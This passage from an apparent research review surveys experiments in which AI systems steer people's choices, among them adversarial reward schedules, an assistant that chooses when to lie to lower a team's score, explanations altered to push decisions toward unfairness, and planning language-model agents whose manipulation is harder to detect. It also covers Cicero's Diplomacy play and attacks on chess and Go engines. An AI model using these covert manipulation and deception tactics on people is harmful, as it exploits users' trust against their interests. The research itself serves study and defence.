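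The adversary's tactics were specific to the kind of learner it had trained on. Against Q-learners, the adversary trained on Q-learners achieved 73.4%, but the one trained on human data only 55.2%. The adversary trained on Q-learners did similarly badly against the learner model of human choices, achieving 58.1%. A behavioural model can therefore be enough to steer people, provided it matches how those people make choices.

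### Inducing errors and exploiting trust

Dezfouli and colleagues tried the same approach on two other tasks. One was a go/no-go task, in which subjects press a key when they see one shape and hold back when they see another. The second shape appeared on 10% of the 350 trials, and the adversary could choose only which trials those were. They fitted a learner model to 770 people and tested the adversary on 139 others, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

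This adversary received no information about the person it was facing, not even their earlier responses, so it could use only general tendencies in how people behave. People in the training data failed to withhold their responses more often late in the session, so the adversary placed more of the rare shapes there, but spaced them out enough that subjects would not stay alert for them. The increase of about two errors is small, but it is the study's clearest evidence for the first prediction because the adversary did not use any individual's internal state.

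The other task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the subject received 20 units of money and could send some to a partner. The experimenter tripled whatever the subject sent. The adversary played the partner and could return 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled amount.

The researchers fitted the learner model to 232 people whose partner had returned random amounts, then trained two adversaries. The selfish adversary tried to earn as much as possible, and the fair adversary tried to make both players' total earnings equal. With new subjects, the selfish adversary earned significantly more than either the random partner or the fair adversary, and the fair adversary left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either of the others. The selfish adversary made high repayments at the start, cut them sharply once subjects were investing, and returned nothing in the last round.

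People would describe this as winning someone's trust and then betraying it. However, the learner model had only three units in its recurrent layer, according to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues, while the model of human subjects in the two-choice task had ten. The training data showed that people invest more after a generous repayment. A manipulator that can predict this and plan ahead will learn to be generous early to get larger investments later, whether or not it represents the subject as expecting more generosity.

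All three experiments tested new people, but on the task used to train the learner model. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary may push people into situations that were rare in the training data, where the learner model's predictions are poor. They kept their networks small partly to limit this problem.

### Psychology and statistics in competition

The two-choice task came from a contest that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). They wanted to know whether quantitative models of choice could steer people better than the qualitative principles psychologists use, such as the tendency of first impressions to last. Researchers could submit a fixed schedule of rewards or a program that adapted to each participant's choices. Both had to follow the rule of 25 rewards per side.

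Before the contest, Dan and Loewenstein compared several approaches on a simulated Q-learner. The percentages show how often it chose the target.

| Basis of the schedule | Fixed in advance | Adapts to choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: target rewards first, others last | 55% | Not tested |
| Correct model of the learner | 64% | 70% |
| Wrong model of the learner | 53% | 52% |

An accurate model was a large advantage, but a precise model of the wrong learner did worse than the rule of thumb.

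The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. The overall winner was RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), which Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. With RaCaS, participants chose the target 69.8% of the time. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the idea came from informal trials in which colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic of the rewards. The designers guessed that people would find a pattern attractive in itself.

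RaCaS first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth and every fifth, before making rewards more frequent again. If the participant tries the other side, the pattern pauses until they commit to the target again. Rewards on the other side mostly appear at the same time as a target reward, when a participant following the pattern is unlikely to choose the other side. Any remaining rewards on that side come at the end.

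Participants found roughly three rewards on the target side for each one on the other side. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that this gave participants a false estimate of the other side's value, which made them explore it even less. On average, participants earned no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the rest, so the harm in this task was about three cents.

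RaCaS relies on a claim about what people want and expect, but the program represents neither. It tracks recent choices, the trial number and the rewards still to be placed. The designers used a theory of the participant's mind to write the rules, and the program just follows them. A system can therefore use a tactic that depends on people's beliefs without modelling mental states itself, if someone else has done the reasoning or training has found the same tactic.

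Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein reached a different conclusion about intuition in their own paper on the contest. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the most effective schedule used a model called CATIE, which combines several known tendencies, including following trends, repeating earlier choices and exploring. That schedule did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or qualitative intuition. This is consistent with RaCaS's victory if the comparison covers only schedules fixed in advance. Even among fixed schedules, the margin may have been small, because *Behind RaCaS* reports that the RaCaS designers' best intuitive one reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner.

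The contest does not simply rank psychology against statistics, because CATIE is both psychological and quantitative, and RaCaS had the advantage of seeing each participant's choices. The fitted network of Dezfouli and colleagues achieved almost the same result as RaCaS, 70%, but with different participants. The successful approaches all have a good account of how people respond to sequences of rewards, though they reached it in quite different ways.

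### Do adversaries change how people learn?

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) analyses how such schedules affect people's choices over time. It replaces the larger recurrent networks with ones that have only four hidden units, so that researchers can map how the internal state moves. *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2024) had already used small networks in this way.

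The analysis centres on fixed points. If the same event keeps happening, such as choosing one option and getting nothing, the network's preference eventually settles at a fixed value. George and colleagues report that in a two-choice task, adversarial rewards moved this value from −0.24 to +1.11. If the values are log-odds, as their units suggest, the corresponding probabilities are:

1 / (1 + e^0.24) = 0.44 and 1 / (1 + e^−1.11) = 0.75

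On this reading, repeated failure would normally make a person slightly disinclined to choose the option, but under an adversary the person would keep choosing it three times in four. The analysis showed a similar reversal in a go/no-go task. George and colleagues conclude that adversaries reshape the whole pattern of a person's decisions rather than just nudging the person on each trial.

The way an adversary assigns rewards could also explain the reversal. An adversary tends to withhold rewards from the target when the subject already strongly prefers it. An unrewarded choice of the target will therefore often precede another choice of the target, and a network fitted to these data may learn this link even if the subject's way of learning never changed. Researchers could check by fitting the same small networks to simulated Q-learners, with and without an adversary. These learners follow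 a fixed rule, so if the fixed points also reversed for them, a reversal in human data would not show that people had begun to learn differently.

George and colleagues propose detecting manipulation by flagging users whose fixed point drifts outside the natural range. They also found that the fixed point's value before any manipulation predicted how susceptible people would be, with a correlation of −0.60, which accounts for about 36% of the variation between people. A manipulator could use the same measure to choose its victims, though it would then know a trait of theirs rather than what they currently believe.

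### A trust model against a fitted network

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, came closest to directly comparing the two kinds of model. Teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. Each student first answered alone. The team then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and divided "influence points" among its members and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and it saw the correct answer after every round.

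The assistant was right 75% of the time in the first ten rounds. In the remaining 15, it chose when to lie to try to lower the score. When it lied, it backed the answer of the student who had been most accurate so far, if that answer was wrong.

Suppose each student gives 40% of their points to the assistant and 20% to each member of the team, and two of the three students are right. If the assistant is honest, 80% of the points go to correct answers, compared with 40% if it lies and 67% if it is removed and its points are shared out in proportion. But lying also reduces the assistant's influence in later rounds, so it has to decide which lies are worth that loss. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, an earlier paper by Lu, Li and colleagues, studied attacks that aim to destroy trust in an AI, whereas this attacker needed to keep some of the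 students' trust.

One version of the attacker planned with a psychological model of trust. If the assistant has been right nₛ times and wrong n_f times, a student's average trust in it is:

trust = (1 + wₛnₛ) / (2 + wₛnₛ + w_f n_f)

The weights wₛ and w_f set how strongly the student reacts to successes and failures. With weights of 1 and 2, the student's trust in an assistant that has been right seven times and wrong three times is 0.53. Another correct answer raises it to 0.56, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.47. This is a small mental-state model, because it represents the student's opinion of the assistant and derives the points from it. The opinion can also be false, since the assistant's past record is little help in predicting whether it is about to lie.

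The other version used a behavioural model, a neural network that predicted the division of points directly from the round number, who was right, and everyone's average performance over the last five rounds.

Twelve teams faced the trust model and 13 faced the network. Scores under the network's attack were significantly lower than without an attack (p < 0.01) and lower than under the trust model's attack (p < 0.05). The trust model's attack did not lower scores significantly (p = 0.12). Every team played its honest rounds first, so tiredness or harder questions might explain part of the fall, though not the difference between the attackers.

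This looks like a victory for the behavioural model, but the attackers differed in several other ways:

| | Trust model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| History used | All earlier rounds | Last five rounds |
| Planning | To the end of the game | Five rounds ahead |
| Objective | Increase the damage compared with having no assistant, with an added penalty | Minimise the team's score |

In the trust model, the students' trust in one another does not depend on what the assistant does, so neither does the score they would get without the assistant. Maximising the damage is therefore the same as minimising the score, and the objectives in effect differ only in the added penalty, which depends on the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. The researchers included the penalty to compensate for the trust model's performance, and it may have made the attacker using that model choose different lies.

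The trust model also predicted how students would divide their points less accurately than assuming that everyone gets an equal share. The experiment therefore compared a good behavioural model with a weak mental-state model. The abstract of the 2026 version of *Learning to Lie*, however, says that the trust model's predictions do not lag far behind the network's. A better test would give both models the same history, objective and planning horizon, and would first check that they predict students' behaviour about equally well.

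The students learned to distrust the assistant, most clearly when the network controlled it, but by then it had already lowered their scores. Neither attacker used the students' discussions, which evidently contain information that their record of right and wrong answers does not. When Musaffar and colleagues asked language models to divide the points from records of the same games, the models scored noticeably higher if they could read the discussions. An attacker that could read them might detect suspicion before it affected the points.

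### Explanations designed to mislead

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) used a behavioural model in a setting closer to ordinary work. With an AI's help, participants judged things such as whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend, or whether a text is biased or toxic. The AI gave a recommendation and an explanation showing how much each feature, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the recommendation.

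For each task, Li and Yin fitted a small network to the decisions of 42 to 80 people. The network predicted a participant's decision from the features of the case, the AI's recommendation and the explanation. They then altered the explanation step by step to make a target decision more likely. The features' contributions in the explanation still had to add up in favour of the AI's actual recommendation, so that the explanation would not openly contradict it.

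One test used altered explanations to make participants' decisions unfair. In the income task, for example, the explanations pushed participants towards judging that men earned more than $50,000 and women less. Everyone saw the same recommendations, and only the explanations differed. The altered explanations made decisions significantly more unfair than standard ones did, and participants generally noticed nothing wrong with the explanations. The same technique, when used to help participants, improved their decisions in most of the tasks.

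The network correctly predicted only 65% to 79% of decisions. It received one case at a time, with no record of the participant's earlier behaviour, so it could not have followed an individual's changing beliefs. It was still good enough to be used for covert and harmful influence. This supports the first prediction in a richer task than choosing between two squares. It is a weaker test of the second, because the new explanations were altered in ways already present in the training data, by removing or exaggerating some contributions.

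### Belief change, concealment and unfamiliar settings

These experiments mostly record people's choices, not their reasons. The participants who followed RaCaS may have believed that the target side was more rewarding, enjoyed predicting the next reward, or wanted to avoid the uncertainty of the other side. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish between such explanations, and suggest asking participants how confident they were and whether they could reproduce the pattern.

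The tasks are also easy tests of concealment. Someone choosing between two squares has little reason to suspect an opponent, and the adversary loses nothing if they do. In the trivia game, suspicion did count against the assistant, which failed to avoid it.

Conversations with language models are closer to everyday manipulation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment in which people discussed financial and emotional decisions with a neutral agent, a manipulative one, or a manipulative one given explicit psychological strategies. The groups' ratings of the options did not differ beforehand. After the conversations, the type of agent had a clear effect on ratings, accounting for about 16% of the variation for the best financial option and 9% for the best emotional one, after allowing for other factors. Ratings are closer to opinions than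 button presses are, but they still don't show which beliefs about the option changed.

Planning may make such manipulation harder to spot. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025), researchers told language-model agents to lead simulated users towards bad decisions. Agents that first made a plan scored lower on measures of detectable manipulation, and users resisted them less. The agents also adapted to individual users. One user, for example, was reassured with references to his dog and his love of Formula 1. Because language models played the users, the lower resistance may reflect the models' behaviour rather than how people would respond.

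A language model has learned from such a wide range of text that it can try tactics for which no experimenter has collected data, so it is a better candidate than the small networks for manipulating people in unfamiliar settings. This ability does not show that the model works out what its user believes. Carroll and colleagues note that a model could pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating novels and other text that contain it.

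The two-choice task could test the second prediction more sharply. Suppose that after 60 trials a subject has found 15 rewards on the target and three on the other side. Researchers then tell the subject on screen, truthfully, that each side has 25 rewards in total. A subject who thinks that rewards wait until someone finds them will expect ten more on the target and 22 on the other side, and should switch. A subject who realises that missed rewards are lost cannot infer this, and may stay. A learner model trained without announcements could not tell these subjects apart, but a model of what each one believes about the rewards could predict who will switch. Researchers could match two adversaries, one using each kind of model, so that they steer people equally well before the announcement. If only the adversary with the mental-state model kept its influence afterwards, that would be good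 evidence for the second prediction.

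## Game engines that win by inducing mistakes

A chess engine that starts without its queen can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. The adversaries in the reward experiments could control which choices were rewarded, but a game engine can influence its opponent only through its own moves. Programs that win this way differ in how much they model the opponent. The simplest use only the assumption that the opponent has a lower rating, while a program that attacks the Go engine KataGo predicts KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network.

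### Assuming a weaker opponent

In odds chess, the stronger side gives up one or more pieces before the game. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that before 2023, even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 at such odds. Their searches look for the opponent's best replies. If those replies defeat every move, the engine has little reason to prefer a position that a person would find difficult.

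Lc0 (2023), the project that develops Leela, introduced a partial solution called contempt. Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position, and contempt adjusts these estimates for a rating gap that the user enters. The project suggested a gap of 250 points for games in which Leela starts without a knight. Under the Elo formula, that gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 81% from an equal position. *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on Lichess* (Naphthalin, 2023) gives a contempt setting of 500 for the first public bot, which corresponds to an expected score of 95%.

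This is a very crude model of the opponent, because it contains no information about which mistakes people make. Contempt also leaves the network's move suggestions unchanged, and the search still finds tactics that the assumed opponent would miss. The engine therefore still rates a trap as bad if its search reaches the reply that refutes it.

Contempt was nevertheless enough to beat most strong players. *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024) reports that in one month the bot scored about 92% playing without its queenside knight, against opponents with an average rating of 2389. But in March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat it 7–3. He had played through more than 250 of its games, and set out to exchange queens and keep the positions simple and quiet.

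With larger handicaps, contempt worked less well. Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that the standard network sometimes played as if its missing bishops were still on the board. The best contempt setting also changed little with the size of the handicap, which suggests that contempt helped mainly by producing sensible openings and avoiding forced exchanges. Avoiding exchanges generally helps any side that is behind in material, since facing nine pieces with eight is better than facing five with four. Some of the bot's success may therefore have had little to do with human error.

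### Learning how people reply

In 2024 the project began training networks specifically for odds games. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, says that the training games pitted Leela with contempt against an engine that emulated strong human play. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, identifies the early opponents as networks such as "Maia 1900" and "Maia 2200", which imitate human play. Members of the project later trained similar networks.

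In the same discussion, Kolby McGowan, who generated many of these games, explains that the two sides never swap colours. The network learns how to play a piece down with one colour and how people reply with the other, so it models how a typical strong player behaves. The project's posts do not describe any model of the individual opponent.

The new network played 18 knight-odds games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14, drawing two and losing two. Lenderman had 15 minutes per game plus ten seconds per move, far more time than Navara had. The two matches had different opponents, so the comparison is only suggestive, but Kaufman also says the trained networks were much stronger than contempt alone.

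Predicting human replies has limited value if the search then overrides the prediction. Suppose an engine plays Black in the opening example and is choosing between the quiet pawn move to d6 and the knight move that openly attacks White's queen. Say the knight move gives Black an expected score of 0.55. The pawn move gives 0.95 if White overlooks the attack and develops the bishop, but only 0.50 if White retreats the queen. At first, the search expects the bishop move 60% of the time, so it values the pawn move at:

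0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

As the search continues, it finds that the bishop move loses the queen. It then concentrates on the retreat, and the value of the pawn move falls towards 0.50. The engine chooses the knight move because its search assumes that White will also see that the bishop move loses the queen.

Joshi's method, search-contempt, stops this from happening. It searches normally until it has examined an opponent's position a set number of times, N. It then freezes the share of visits that each reply has received:

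P(reply) = visits to that reply / N

From then on, the search samples the opponent's replies from these fixed probabilities and keeps improving the engine's own moves. If the probabilities above were fixed at 60% and 40%, the pawn move would keep its value of 0.77 however long the search ran.

Joshi tested both kinds of search against a fixed opponent, with the engine starting without its queen. The table shows the percentage of games the engine won.

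| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Extra search eventually weakened the ordinary version, which is consistent with the search leading it to reject moves that set traps. The project added search-contempt to the bots in February 2025, and Joshi reports a gain of about 150 Elo points against people online.

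The frozen replies come from a short search, so the method treats the opponent as short-sighted. This is close to modelling a blind spot, since the engine looks for positions that seem fine at first but turn out badly on closer inspection. But the method stores only move probabilities and doesn't record that a player has missed a particular fact.

Setting traps can also weaken the engine's own position. In one of Joshi's self-play games, the method gave up a balanced position for one worth −0.82, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss. The raw network had evaluated the new position as almost exactly even. McGowan says the bots now divide their effort between ordinary search and the frozen replies to prevent most blunders of this kind.

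### A million games against people

By 6 December 2025, the five Leela odds bots had played 1,002,197 games, about 70% of them without a queen. Their recent results against strong players include:

| Date | Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| 2025 | Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
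| November 2025 | Rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| March 2026 | Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Lost 20–14 |

Nakamura and Xiong are both among the world's leading blitz players. In Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Xiong is the only player with a winning score at that handicap, although titled players played more than 400 games at the same speed. The bot used a network trained for a different handicap, the missing rook, so its training carried over to some extent.

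Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* says that the bots won the November games there by keeping positions complicated until people overlooked something. Nobody beat the bot with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured with Stockfish, and some players lost with scores above 90%. The bot performed about 600 Elo points worse in these slow games than in blitz, when people have less time to think. Standard estimates put the difference in human play between the two speeds at about 500 points.

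The same event exposed a weakness in the bot's model of its opponents. The bot assumes its opponent is strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap, so it often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening has gone badly. Weaker players accept these draws, even though the bot would probably beat them if it played on. Its performance rating was 2417 against titled players but only 2321 overall. A system that estimated its opponent's strength could avoid these draws, even with a purely behavioural model.

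It is unclear how much of the bots' strength comes from exploiting human errors, because the project also upgraded its hardware and opening moves, and published a controlled comparison only for search-contempt. Another player suggested that the bots' tricks would probably work less well on engines, but Kaufman (2025) disagreed in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, arguing that avoiding exchanges helps against any opponent. Kaufman also reports that giving odds to a human-imitating bot produces similar results to giving odds to a person of the same strength, which supports using such networks as stand-ins for people, at least in training.

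None of this success required representing what the player believes. Setting these traps also isn't manipulation in the sense used earlier, covert influence at a person's expense. The player loses only a game. Each trap is hidden, but people who choose to challenge a clearly labelled bot know that chess players set traps and have agreed to face them.

### Engines with a copy of the weaker player

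The odds bots learned from a mixture of human-like opponents. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) instead gave some engines the actual network they would face. In their version of team chess, each side has a strong engine and a weak partner. A coin toss before every move decides which one plays, and they cannot consult. The weak partner on both sides was Maia 1100, the weakest of the Maia networks.

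A good team engine should leave positions that its own partner can handle and the opposing weak player cannot. Hamade and colleagues built three:

- The *expector* simulates the next two half-moves for every possible result of the coin tosses. It uses models of the other three players and asks a strong engine for the chance of winning in each case.
- The *tree* engine adds search to Maia, so it explores the continuations that Maia considers likely.
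- The *attuned* engine is a version of Leela with further training on these team games.

"Tricking" here means the extra win probability, in percentage points, that the opposing Maia lost on the move immediately after the engine's own. The measure adjusts for differences in the positions the teams faced.

| Engine | Tricking by this engine | Tricking by ordinary Leela in the same games |
|---|---|---|
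| Expector | 1.38 | −0.27 |
| Tree | 0.54 | −0.03 |
| Attuned | 0.25 | −0.01 |

The expector's figure is substantial, since the opposing Maia lost an average of 4.21 points per move in those games, while the expector's own Maia partner lost only 3.37. To achieve this, the expector played slightly worse moves than Leela, losing 1.37 points per move compared with Leela's 1.16. Its team scored 66.5% against the team with ordinary Leela, but in normal chess it scored only 14% against Leela. Its advantage therefore came from tricking the weak opponent and helping its weak partner.

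An engine that exploits one weak player may fail with another of the same strength. Hamade and colleagues adjusted a version of Stockfish to play at the same level as Maia 1100. Engines trained with Maia lost when this Stockfish replaced it, and engines trained with this Stockfish lost when Maia replaced it. The human-data adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues also did much worse against Q-learners. Engines designed for Maia 1100 sometimes failed with Maia 1900, perhaps because the stronger network avoided their traps, which then backfired. The chess tests changed the partner as well as the opponent, so they cannot show how much of the failure came from tricking alone.

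Knowing a weak player's individual habits was useful to the expector, but an approximate model still helped. Hamade and colleagues replaced the weak players with 23 networks, each trained to imitate one person, while the expector kept using the general Maia network with the nearest rating. The expector's median score fell to 53.3%, but it was still clearly ahead with 18 of the 23.

The expector needs a prediction of Maia's move and an evaluation of the resulting position. It does not examine Maia's activations or represent what Maia has overlooked. The opponents were networks with no interests to harm, so inducing their mistakes is not manipulation. Hamade and colleagues name tests with human players as the next step. The odds bots suggest that similar methods would work on people, although the bots use different networks and search.

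### Cicero's "intents"

Language gives a program another way to influence an opponent. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe. They negotiate in private, then submit their orders simultaneously, and they can break their promises. Meta's Cicero, from 2022, was the first program to play the full game at a human level. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league.

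The abstract of *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) says that Cicero infers players' "beliefs and intentions", but the technical details describe something more limited than a model of mental states. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) defines the "intents" behind a message as planned orders for its sender and recipient. The "belief distribution" that Cicero calculates for other players is the set of probabilities it assigns to their actions, so it represents Cicero's beliefs rather than theirs.

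To write a message to Germany, Cicero first chooses its own orders and predicts Germany's from the board and the conversation so far. For its proposal, it considers only actions that are at least a tenth as probable as the most likely action under each of two models. One model combines human habits with what would benefit Germany, and the other imitates what people propose in such conversations. Of these actions, Cicero chooses the one that would benefit itself most. A language model turns the two sets of orders into a message, and several filters discard messages that look nonsensical or strategically harmful.

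Suppose both models give Germany a 50% chance of moving to Denmark, 20% of moving to Sweden and 3% of moving to Holland. Holland falls below the 5% threshold, so Cicero won't suggest it. If Cicero gains more from a move to Sweden than from one to Denmark, it will suggest Sweden. It can do this without representing what Germany thinks about Cicero's honesty or the other players' plans.

Cicero models more than habit, because it partly derives other players' orders from what they stand to gain. Chess engines do something similar when they look for an opponent's best reply. In both cases the goal comes from the rules of the game, so the program does not have to infer it from the player's behaviour. Cicero's forecasts also depend on what has already happened in the game, so they can change when a player makes a promise. That could capture some effects of a belief without representing the belief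 separately.

### Did Cicero win by persuading people?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero in 24 further games. Two to four people played in each game, knowing that computers were also playing, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. Cicero won 20 of the games, but it held 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good.

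To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people for their planned orders before each round of negotiation. If Germany planned to enter the North Sea, England suggested Sweden, and Germany went to Sweden, England's attempt counted as a success. A program extracted the suggestions from the messages. Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts with people, compared with 21.1% for people's attempts with one another.

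Cicero also appears to have broken fewer promises than people did. The program detected a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. These figures are uncertain because only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real. Even so, people marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people.

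This combination suggests that Cicero failed to manage what people believed about it. A negotiator who noticed an ally's suspicion could offer reassurance or a more credible proposal. Cicero may therefore have persuaded people so rarely because it lacked a model of the listener's beliefs. But the players knew about the computers and became good at spotting them, so they may have trusted the computers less. An experiment that hid every player's identity would help separate these explanations.

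Another experiment in the study suggests that Cicero's strength lies mainly in its choice of orders rather than its messages. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the researchers varied which messages got through. The most helpful kind of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Messages might matter more with human opponents.

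It is harder to say whether Cicero manipulated people than whether the chess bots did. Cicero chose messages for their effect on the recipient and for its own benefit. In the 2022 league, Meta did not tell participants that they were playing an AI in that particular game, though the website disclosed that it took part in AI research. Meta wanted a blind test and informed everyone afterwards, according to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Diplomacy players agree to face self-interested and even dishonest rivals, but these players had not knowingly agreed to face a machine. Cicero's influence was therefore partly covert, although the only harm was a worse result in a game. The case for calling it manipulation is much weaker in the 2024 games, where people knew about the computers.

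More recently, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general language models without special training for Diplomacy. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a smaller model. The software labelled each relationship on a scale from enemy (−2) to ally (+2). When nobody could negotiate, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2. When players could negotiate, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could be due to chance. There is no sign here that o3 gained its advantage by influencing others through conversation. The opponents were language models, so the experiment cannot show how well either model would manipulate people.

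### Beating KataGo with its own predictions

An attack on KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, used the most precise opponent model. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its search, the adversary used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

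The adversary was not an especially good Go player. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo kept rating its position as winning until it could no longer save the stones. In the terms used here, KataGo had a false first-order belief that its stones were safe. The adversary didn't need to represent that belief, because KataGo's move probabilities already showed that it would not defend the stones.

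The weakness was also stable enough to exploit without predicting each move. A strong amateur learned the strategy and beat top Go programs with it, without a computer's help during play. The same tactic keeps working against a fixed copy of KataGo because, unlike a person who has been tricked, it does not learn from its losses.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to defend KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training it on hand-made examples of the trap, training it repeatedly against new adversaries, and replacing its network with a different architecture. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries still beat every defended version most of the time. Most of the new attacks were variants of the same ring trap, so the defences had not fully corrected the underlying error.

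Beating KataGo this way is exploitation of a program, not manipulation of a person, but the technique could be adapted for use against people. McGowan suggests using the Go attack's method in the Leela odds bots, with a human-imitating network running its own separate search on the opponent's turns. The bot would then estimate what a person would find after some thought, without assuming that the person knows everything the bot has found. Joshi proposes using search-contempt for defence as well, since a program that seeks out positions it misjudges could learn from them during training, but has not yet tested whether this would make a Go or chess program harder to trick.
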